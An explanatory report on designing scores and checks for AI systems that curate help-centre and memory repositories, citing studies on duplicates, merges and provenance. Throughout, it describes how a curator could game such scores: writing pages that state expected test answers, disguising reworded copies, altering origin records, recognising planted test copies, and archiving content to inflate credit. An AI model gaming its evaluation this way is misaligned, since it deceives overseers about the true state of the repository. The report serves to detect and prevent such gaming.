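A curator can game the test by writing pages that contain the answers to the expected questions. In an earlier version of Pan and Yu's environment, 80% of the documents the curator wrote stated the answer it had just seen. Such a page helps with only one question, so testing with new questions reveals the problem. Pan and Yu then changed the instructions to say that an index should point to facts, not list them. In the main run, only 2 of the 287 new documents stated an answer. But they used the reader's results to evaluate the finished store, not to reward the curator, so the run can't show how much a curator would game this score if rewarded for it.

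### What each document adds

To score individual documents, the organisation has to separate what each document adds from what the repository already offered. Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a curator with a reward that does this in *Learning to Accumulate Knowledge with Mutual Information*. The curator, Knowledge Weaver, reads records of four attempts at a type of task and writes one piece of advice of up to 100 words. A second, fixed model attempts tasks using stored advice. The tasks come from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

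The marginal gain from a new entry z is

gain(z) = (1/|D|) × Σ [s(q, B_q ∪ {z}) − s(q, B_q)],

where the sum runs over the tasks q in a set D. B_q contains up to three stored entries that a search retrieves for task q, and s is 1 if the second model completes the task with those entries and 0 if it fails. Each set had eight tasks.

A reworded copy should gain almost nothing, because the reader already had its content. Zhao and colleagues show this in an idealised model, where f_i(u) is how much entry i helps with a task of type u and only the most helpful entry counts for each type. A new entry then adds

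∫ max(0, f_z(u) − max_i f_i(u)) du.

If z helps with the same tasks to the same degree as an existing entry, the integral is zero, however z is worded. Suppose instead that each entry's benefit across tasks follows a bell curve of the same width. A new entry centred a tenth of a standard deviation beyond the last one then adds 4% of its standalone value, and one centred two standard deviations away adds 68%.

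Suppose a reader can answer 7 of 10 test questions with the newer password article and none without it. A reader with only a reworded copy can also answer 7, but adding the copy to the original leaves the total at 7, so its marginal gain is 0. A short note with the help-desk line is enough to answer only one question by itself, but adding it to the original raises the total to 8, a marginal gain of 1 question in 10, or 0.1.

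The reward that Zhao and colleagues used would still favour the copy, because it gives equal weight to success with the entry alone and to marginal gain. Leaving out the reward's smaller terms, the copy scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, and the note scores 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.10. They added an entry to the store used in training only if its marginal gain was positive, but they did not apply this filter to the final store. An organisation that wants to discourage copies should leave out the standalone term.

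Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of each part of the reward. The information term rewards words whose probability depends on the particular records the curator has read, which discourages generic advice. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Success with the entry alone | 37.1% | 23.3% |
| Plus the information term | 46.0% | 40.7% |
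| Plus marginal gain | 54.0% | 42.0% |

Marginal gain added 8 points on ALFWorld but only 1.3 on WebShop. Its effect alone is unknown because no run used it without the information term. It is also unclear whether less repetition caused the improvement. The average overlap between the tasks for which one entry was retrieved and those for which another was retrieved barely changed on ALFWorld, from 13.6% with the success-only reward to 12.9% with the full reward. On WebShop, it fell from 24.5% to 15.4%.

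The success-only curator produced reworded duplicates even though nothing penalised it for repetition. Three of its printed ALFWorld entries give the same advice, in different words, to pick up an object before trying to place it. In one of its WebShop stores, 48 of 50 entries begin with "Before". These are selected examples, but they fit the theory that a score for standalone usefulness rewards repeating useful advice. The study didn't test deliberate rewording, because it included no similarity penalty and no attempt to disguise a copy.

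A curator could still earn marginal credit for a copy if the search fails to retrieve the original. The formula always adds the new entry to what the search found, so the copy would seem to supply missing facts. Preventing this requires checking whether the facts already exist elsewhere in the store. The formula also ignores the harm a copy does by pushing another document out of the search results. The organisation can fix this by adding the new entry to the store and running the search again with the same number of results.

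Each training update scored 256 candidate entries on eight tasks, with the entry alone, with the store alone and with both. That takes 6,144 attempts, or 4,352 if candidates written from the same records share the store-only attempts. A help centre could make fewer attempts by scoring only new or heavily edited articles.

Marginal gain also fails to reward a merge. When two correct copies exist, removing either one leaves readers no worse off, so each has a marginal value of zero. A rule that deleted every document without marginal value would delete both. Merging them earns nothing either, because readers do equally well before and after. To make merging pay, the organisation could charge for length:

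score = points for correct answers − c × words in the repository.

If c is 0.02 and a curator merges two 400-word articles into one of 450 words, the merge saves 350 words and gains 7 points. Subtracting the effort assumed in the earlier example, 4 points for a merge and 1 for a rewording, leaves a net gain of 3 for merging and a net loss of 1 for rewording. The length charge is a second measure that merging improves and rewording doesn't, as Kleinberg and Raghavan's result requires. But it also rewards the curator for cutting any fact that the test questions don't cover, so the organisation needs a separate record of the facts.

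### Records of origin

Pan and Yu's software keeps such an account. The curator can see and edit a document's text and links, but it cannot access three other fields that the software stores. These fields identify the original fact the document represents, record whether the curator has written or edited the document, and list any facts the document absorbed in a merge. The software can therefore count missing and repeated facts exactly, without using a model to judge.

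If a help centre kept similar records, rewording the older password article would not change its list of facts, so the software would still find the sign-in steps in two places. After a proper merge, one article would contain the shared steps once and list both originals as sources. If the help-desk line disappeared from every list, the software would report a lost fact.

Keeping the records takes little effort, but software can easily damage them. A merging step in IBM's system rebuilt each entry from a fixed list of fields and dropped the count of lessons behind it without warning. Another version counted a lesson twice when the model repeated its number. Jayaram and colleagues now require the counts across all merged entries to add up to the number of original lessons, and they copy in word for word any lesson the model leaves out. In one run, 290 lessons became 191 entries whose counts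 still had to total 290. *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) similarly requires each updated entry to inherit pointers to all the sources of the old one.

The number of sources for a statement is not evidence that it is true. Several of the IBM agent's lessons contained the same rule, which was to stop reading a list when a page held fewer items than the limit. But the agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page. Likewise, if five help articles give the old 24-hour limit and one gives the new limit, most of the articles are wrong.

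Pan and Yu had exact records because they generated every fact themselves and gave each its own document. A real help centre would first have to extract claims from its articles and group those that entail each other. Otherwise, if two support workers independently explained the same reset, the software would record two unrelated origins and fail to detect the repetition. Any mistake in this grouping would affect every later score, so people should check at least a sample.

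A curator could also make the record stop matching the text. It could delete an article and put the same content in a new one, which has no origin in Pan and Yu's scheme. Or it could remove a fact during an edit while the document keeps its old label. The organisation can catch both only by comparing the text itself.

### Comparing an article before and after an edit

Each edit gives the software two versions of an article, so it doesn't need a similarity search to find them. It can measure how similar each version is to the other articles and count how many of its claims those articles repeat. An edit is suspicious if similarity falls while the number of repeated claims stays the same.

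| Similarity to other articles | Repeated claims | Facts lost from the repository | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | None | Rewording |
| Falls | Fewer | None | Removal of repetition |
| Falls | Fewer | Some | Deletion of content |

People also reword articles to make them clearer, so the organisation shouldn't treat the first row as proof of cheating. It can keep the existing deduction until a claim check confirms that the repetition has gone. This avoids rewarding curators for rewording duplicates without penalising editors who improve a sentence.

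*GVD* (Sediqin, Thoppanahalli and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It describes a system for company guidelines that exist in several versions. The system divides documents into rules and tests whether each rule in a pair entails the other. If the test finds no clear relation, the system isolates the words that differ and sorts the differences into cosmetic rewording, changed values, reversed meanings and added clauses. On 500 expert-labelled pairs, this last step raised F1 for recognising duplicates from 0.85 to 0.93.

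An F1 of 0.93 means the system missed at most about 14% of the duplicates. In the earlier cost example, merging became the better choice once fewer than 25% of rewordings escaped the check, so this accuracy would be enough. But nobody wrote the test pairs to fool the system, and in one printed example, "commercial is announced and heard" and "commercial is announced and follows" count as the same rule, which is debatable. The documents came from the company's clients under confidentiality agreements, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

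The system runs on small models without a large language model, and it sent 381 of 4,396 decisions (8.7%) to people, mostly contradictions and additions to existing rules. But when it searches the store for a match, it treats any rule with a cosine similarity below 0.85 as new, so thorough rewording could still get past it. A before-and-after comparison avoids that weakness because it uses the two articles the software has already flagged.

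A curator could lower the similarity between two articles in many small steps, each too small to look suspicious. The software should compare the current text with the version it first flagged, not with the last one saved. It should also compare newly added articles with recently deleted ones. None of this helps when a curator writes a duplicate in different words from the start, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

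### Planting known copies

The organisation can test what a curator does with reworded duplicates by adding some to a copy of the repository. It takes real articles, has a model or a person reword them, and checks that the facts are the same. It adds the reworded articles, keeps the list of them secret, and lets the curator work. Afterwards it counts how many the curator merged without losing information, left alone, reworded further, or deleted along with facts found nowhere else.

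Published tests of this kind plant contradictions instead of copies. *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (2026) planted 73 conflicts in the documents for 11 business investigations, five to seven in each, by changing a recurring figure in some of the places it appeared. The agents could not see the list of conflicts or the marking rules. An agent succeeded only if its report pointed out the discrepancy and called for someone to resolve it.

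*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) describes how to plant conflicts that look natural. The software finds pairs of passages that share at least two rare terms, each found in at most eight passages. GPT-5.6 then edits one passage so that it contradicts the other. Every edited sentence must occur only once in the collection, so that the researchers can locate it. Four GPT-5.6 judges then check that the passage reads naturally and doesn't contradict itself, that a model couldn't spot the conflict from general knowledge, and that the two statements can't both be true. Each collection has 20 contradictions, 10 within a single file and 10 between two files.

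If the judges planted copies instead, they would check that each version entails the other. Twenty copies are enough to catch a curator who often disguises copies, but not one who rarely does. If a curator disguises none of the 20, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. With 100 copies, that limit falls to 3%.

Planted copies also test whether the checks work. The early version of Pan and Yu's duplicate guard blocked nothing because the model's replies were empty, a fault that one planted copy would have exposed on the first day. Raising the token limit from four to 64 didn't help. The model answered only when the researchers raised the limit to 500, although the answer took about ten tokens.

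Most of the cost is the labour of preparing and checking copies, and the organisation has to keep making new ones. A curator that trains on the same test many times could learn to recognise the test's copies, perhaps because they all have the same date or the style of one model. It could then merge those and reword the rest. Varying the dates, the authors and the models that reword the copies, and comparing the results with a human review of ordinary edits, both make this harder.

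### Repetition that readers need

All these scores could lead a curator to merge pages that should stay separate. A shop may have one refund page for Germany and another for Britain, with the same steps but different deadlines. A software company may need separate instructions for two products, and a hospital may explain a treatment once for doctors and again for patients. A merged page could force readers to work out which sentences apply to them, or leave out the differences.

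Whether two documents are duplicates can depend on what the collection is for. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of scanned documents used to train software to recognise document types, counts two copies of a purchase form as duplicates even when they are filled in for different orders. This makes sense there because the software learns the same layout from both, but deleting one from a company's records would lose an order. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026), on a search tool for journalists, describes pages released twice with different passages blacked out, so one copy reveals names hidden in the other. Those pairs were among the most useful and the easiest to miss.

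Merging can also remove rare but valuable details. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls this "information smoothing". At IBM, Jayaram and colleagues first asked a model for a small set of highly relevant rules and received twelve, which read well. Those twelve rules raised DeepSeek-V3.2's task completion rate by 2.9 points, while the full set of 191 raised it by 9.5. In the full set, 144 entries each came from a single lesson, and a summary tends to drop such lessons.

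A larger store isn't always better, though. The weaker model gpt-oss-120b completed 51.2% of tasks with all 199 of its entries and 55.4% with about 29 selected ones. Jayaram and colleagues conclude that the store should keep every entry and filter them at search time. That works for entries with distinct lessons, but two entries that give conflicting password limits would still need correcting.

Repeated merging can do more damage than a single merge. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 write notes from the correct solutions to 19 puzzles that it could solve without notes, and revise the notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only about half of the puzzles. When it rewrote the notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

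The notes had combined unlike cases and lost the conditions under which advice applied. A merged help article could similarly lose "contractors only" from an instruction. In a larger puzzle test, accuracy was 43.2% when the model could rewrite old notes, 64.0% when it could only add and delete them, and 76.6% when it kept the full solutions. The model was condensing experience into general lessons, which loses more than merging two help articles would. Still, a curator merging in a third article should go back to the originals instead of rewriting its last merged version.

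Short documents are especially at risk. A curator that checks only whether a long guide covers a short notice may merge the notice into the guide even though the notice has its own purpose. Sediqin and colleagues treat two documents as versions of each other only if at least 75% of the rules in each have a close match in the other. On 300 pairs, requiring the match in both directions raised F1 from 0.944 to 0.971.

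### Exemptions and reversible merges

If two articles should stay separate, the organisation can exempt them from the penalty by recording the readers, place and product each one applies to. "Customers in Germany have 14 days" and "customers in Britain have 30 days" then count as different claims, and the steps the two pages share don't add to the penalty. The person responsible for the articles should approve each exemption. Otherwise the curator could avoid the penalty by labelling one password article "for new staff" and the other "for existing staff".

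Editors still have to update exempt articles together when a shared fact changes. The software can link the matching claims and alert the editor of one page when somebody edits the other. Many documentation tools can also store a shared passage once and display it on several pages.

The score should also include a deduction for wrong merges. Suppose a correct merge earns V points, a wrong one costs D, and the curator believes that two articles are true duplicates with probability p. Ignoring effort, merging pays only when

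p > D/(V + D).

A plain duplicate penalty sets D at zero, so merging the two holiday calendars earns as much as merging the password articles. If D is four times V, the curator should merge only when it is more than 80% sure that the documents are duplicates. The organisation can measure wrong merges by planting both reworded copies and look-alikes that should stay separate. If D were very large, the curator would leave most real duplicates unmerged.

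Reversible merges reduce the harm of a mistake, so the organisation can use a smaller D. In *All-Mem* (Lv, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a merge creates a new entry and hides the originals from the main search, but keeps them linked to the new entry. A "split" divides an entry that mixes different subjects into separate entries and archives the mixed one. A model proposes these changes with a confidence score, and the software carries out only those above a set threshold.

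A language model judged 54.6% of All-Mem's answers correct on a test of long conversations, compared with 48.9% for the best rival system. The comparison covers whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of reversible merges. All-Mem's search can follow links into the archive. In a help centre this could bring the 24-hour limit back into search results, so editors should have access to the archive but ordinary searches should exclude it.

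Anand and colleagues give a reason to archive even entries that seem useless. A record unused for ten sessions can become essential to a later question. In their audits, deleting entries by estimated usefulness destroyed needed evidence in 64 to 84% of cases. Pan and Yu go further and log every action, so they can rebuild the store as it stood at any point. When an outage stopped a run after 100 steps, they recovered the store in under two minutes.

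Archiving the originals helps only if somebody notices a bad merge. The organisation could withhold part of the credit for each merge for a month, and cancel that part if an editor restores one of the originals. It should also count a fact as kept only if readers can find it in a live article. Otherwise, the curator could raise its score by archiving half the repository.
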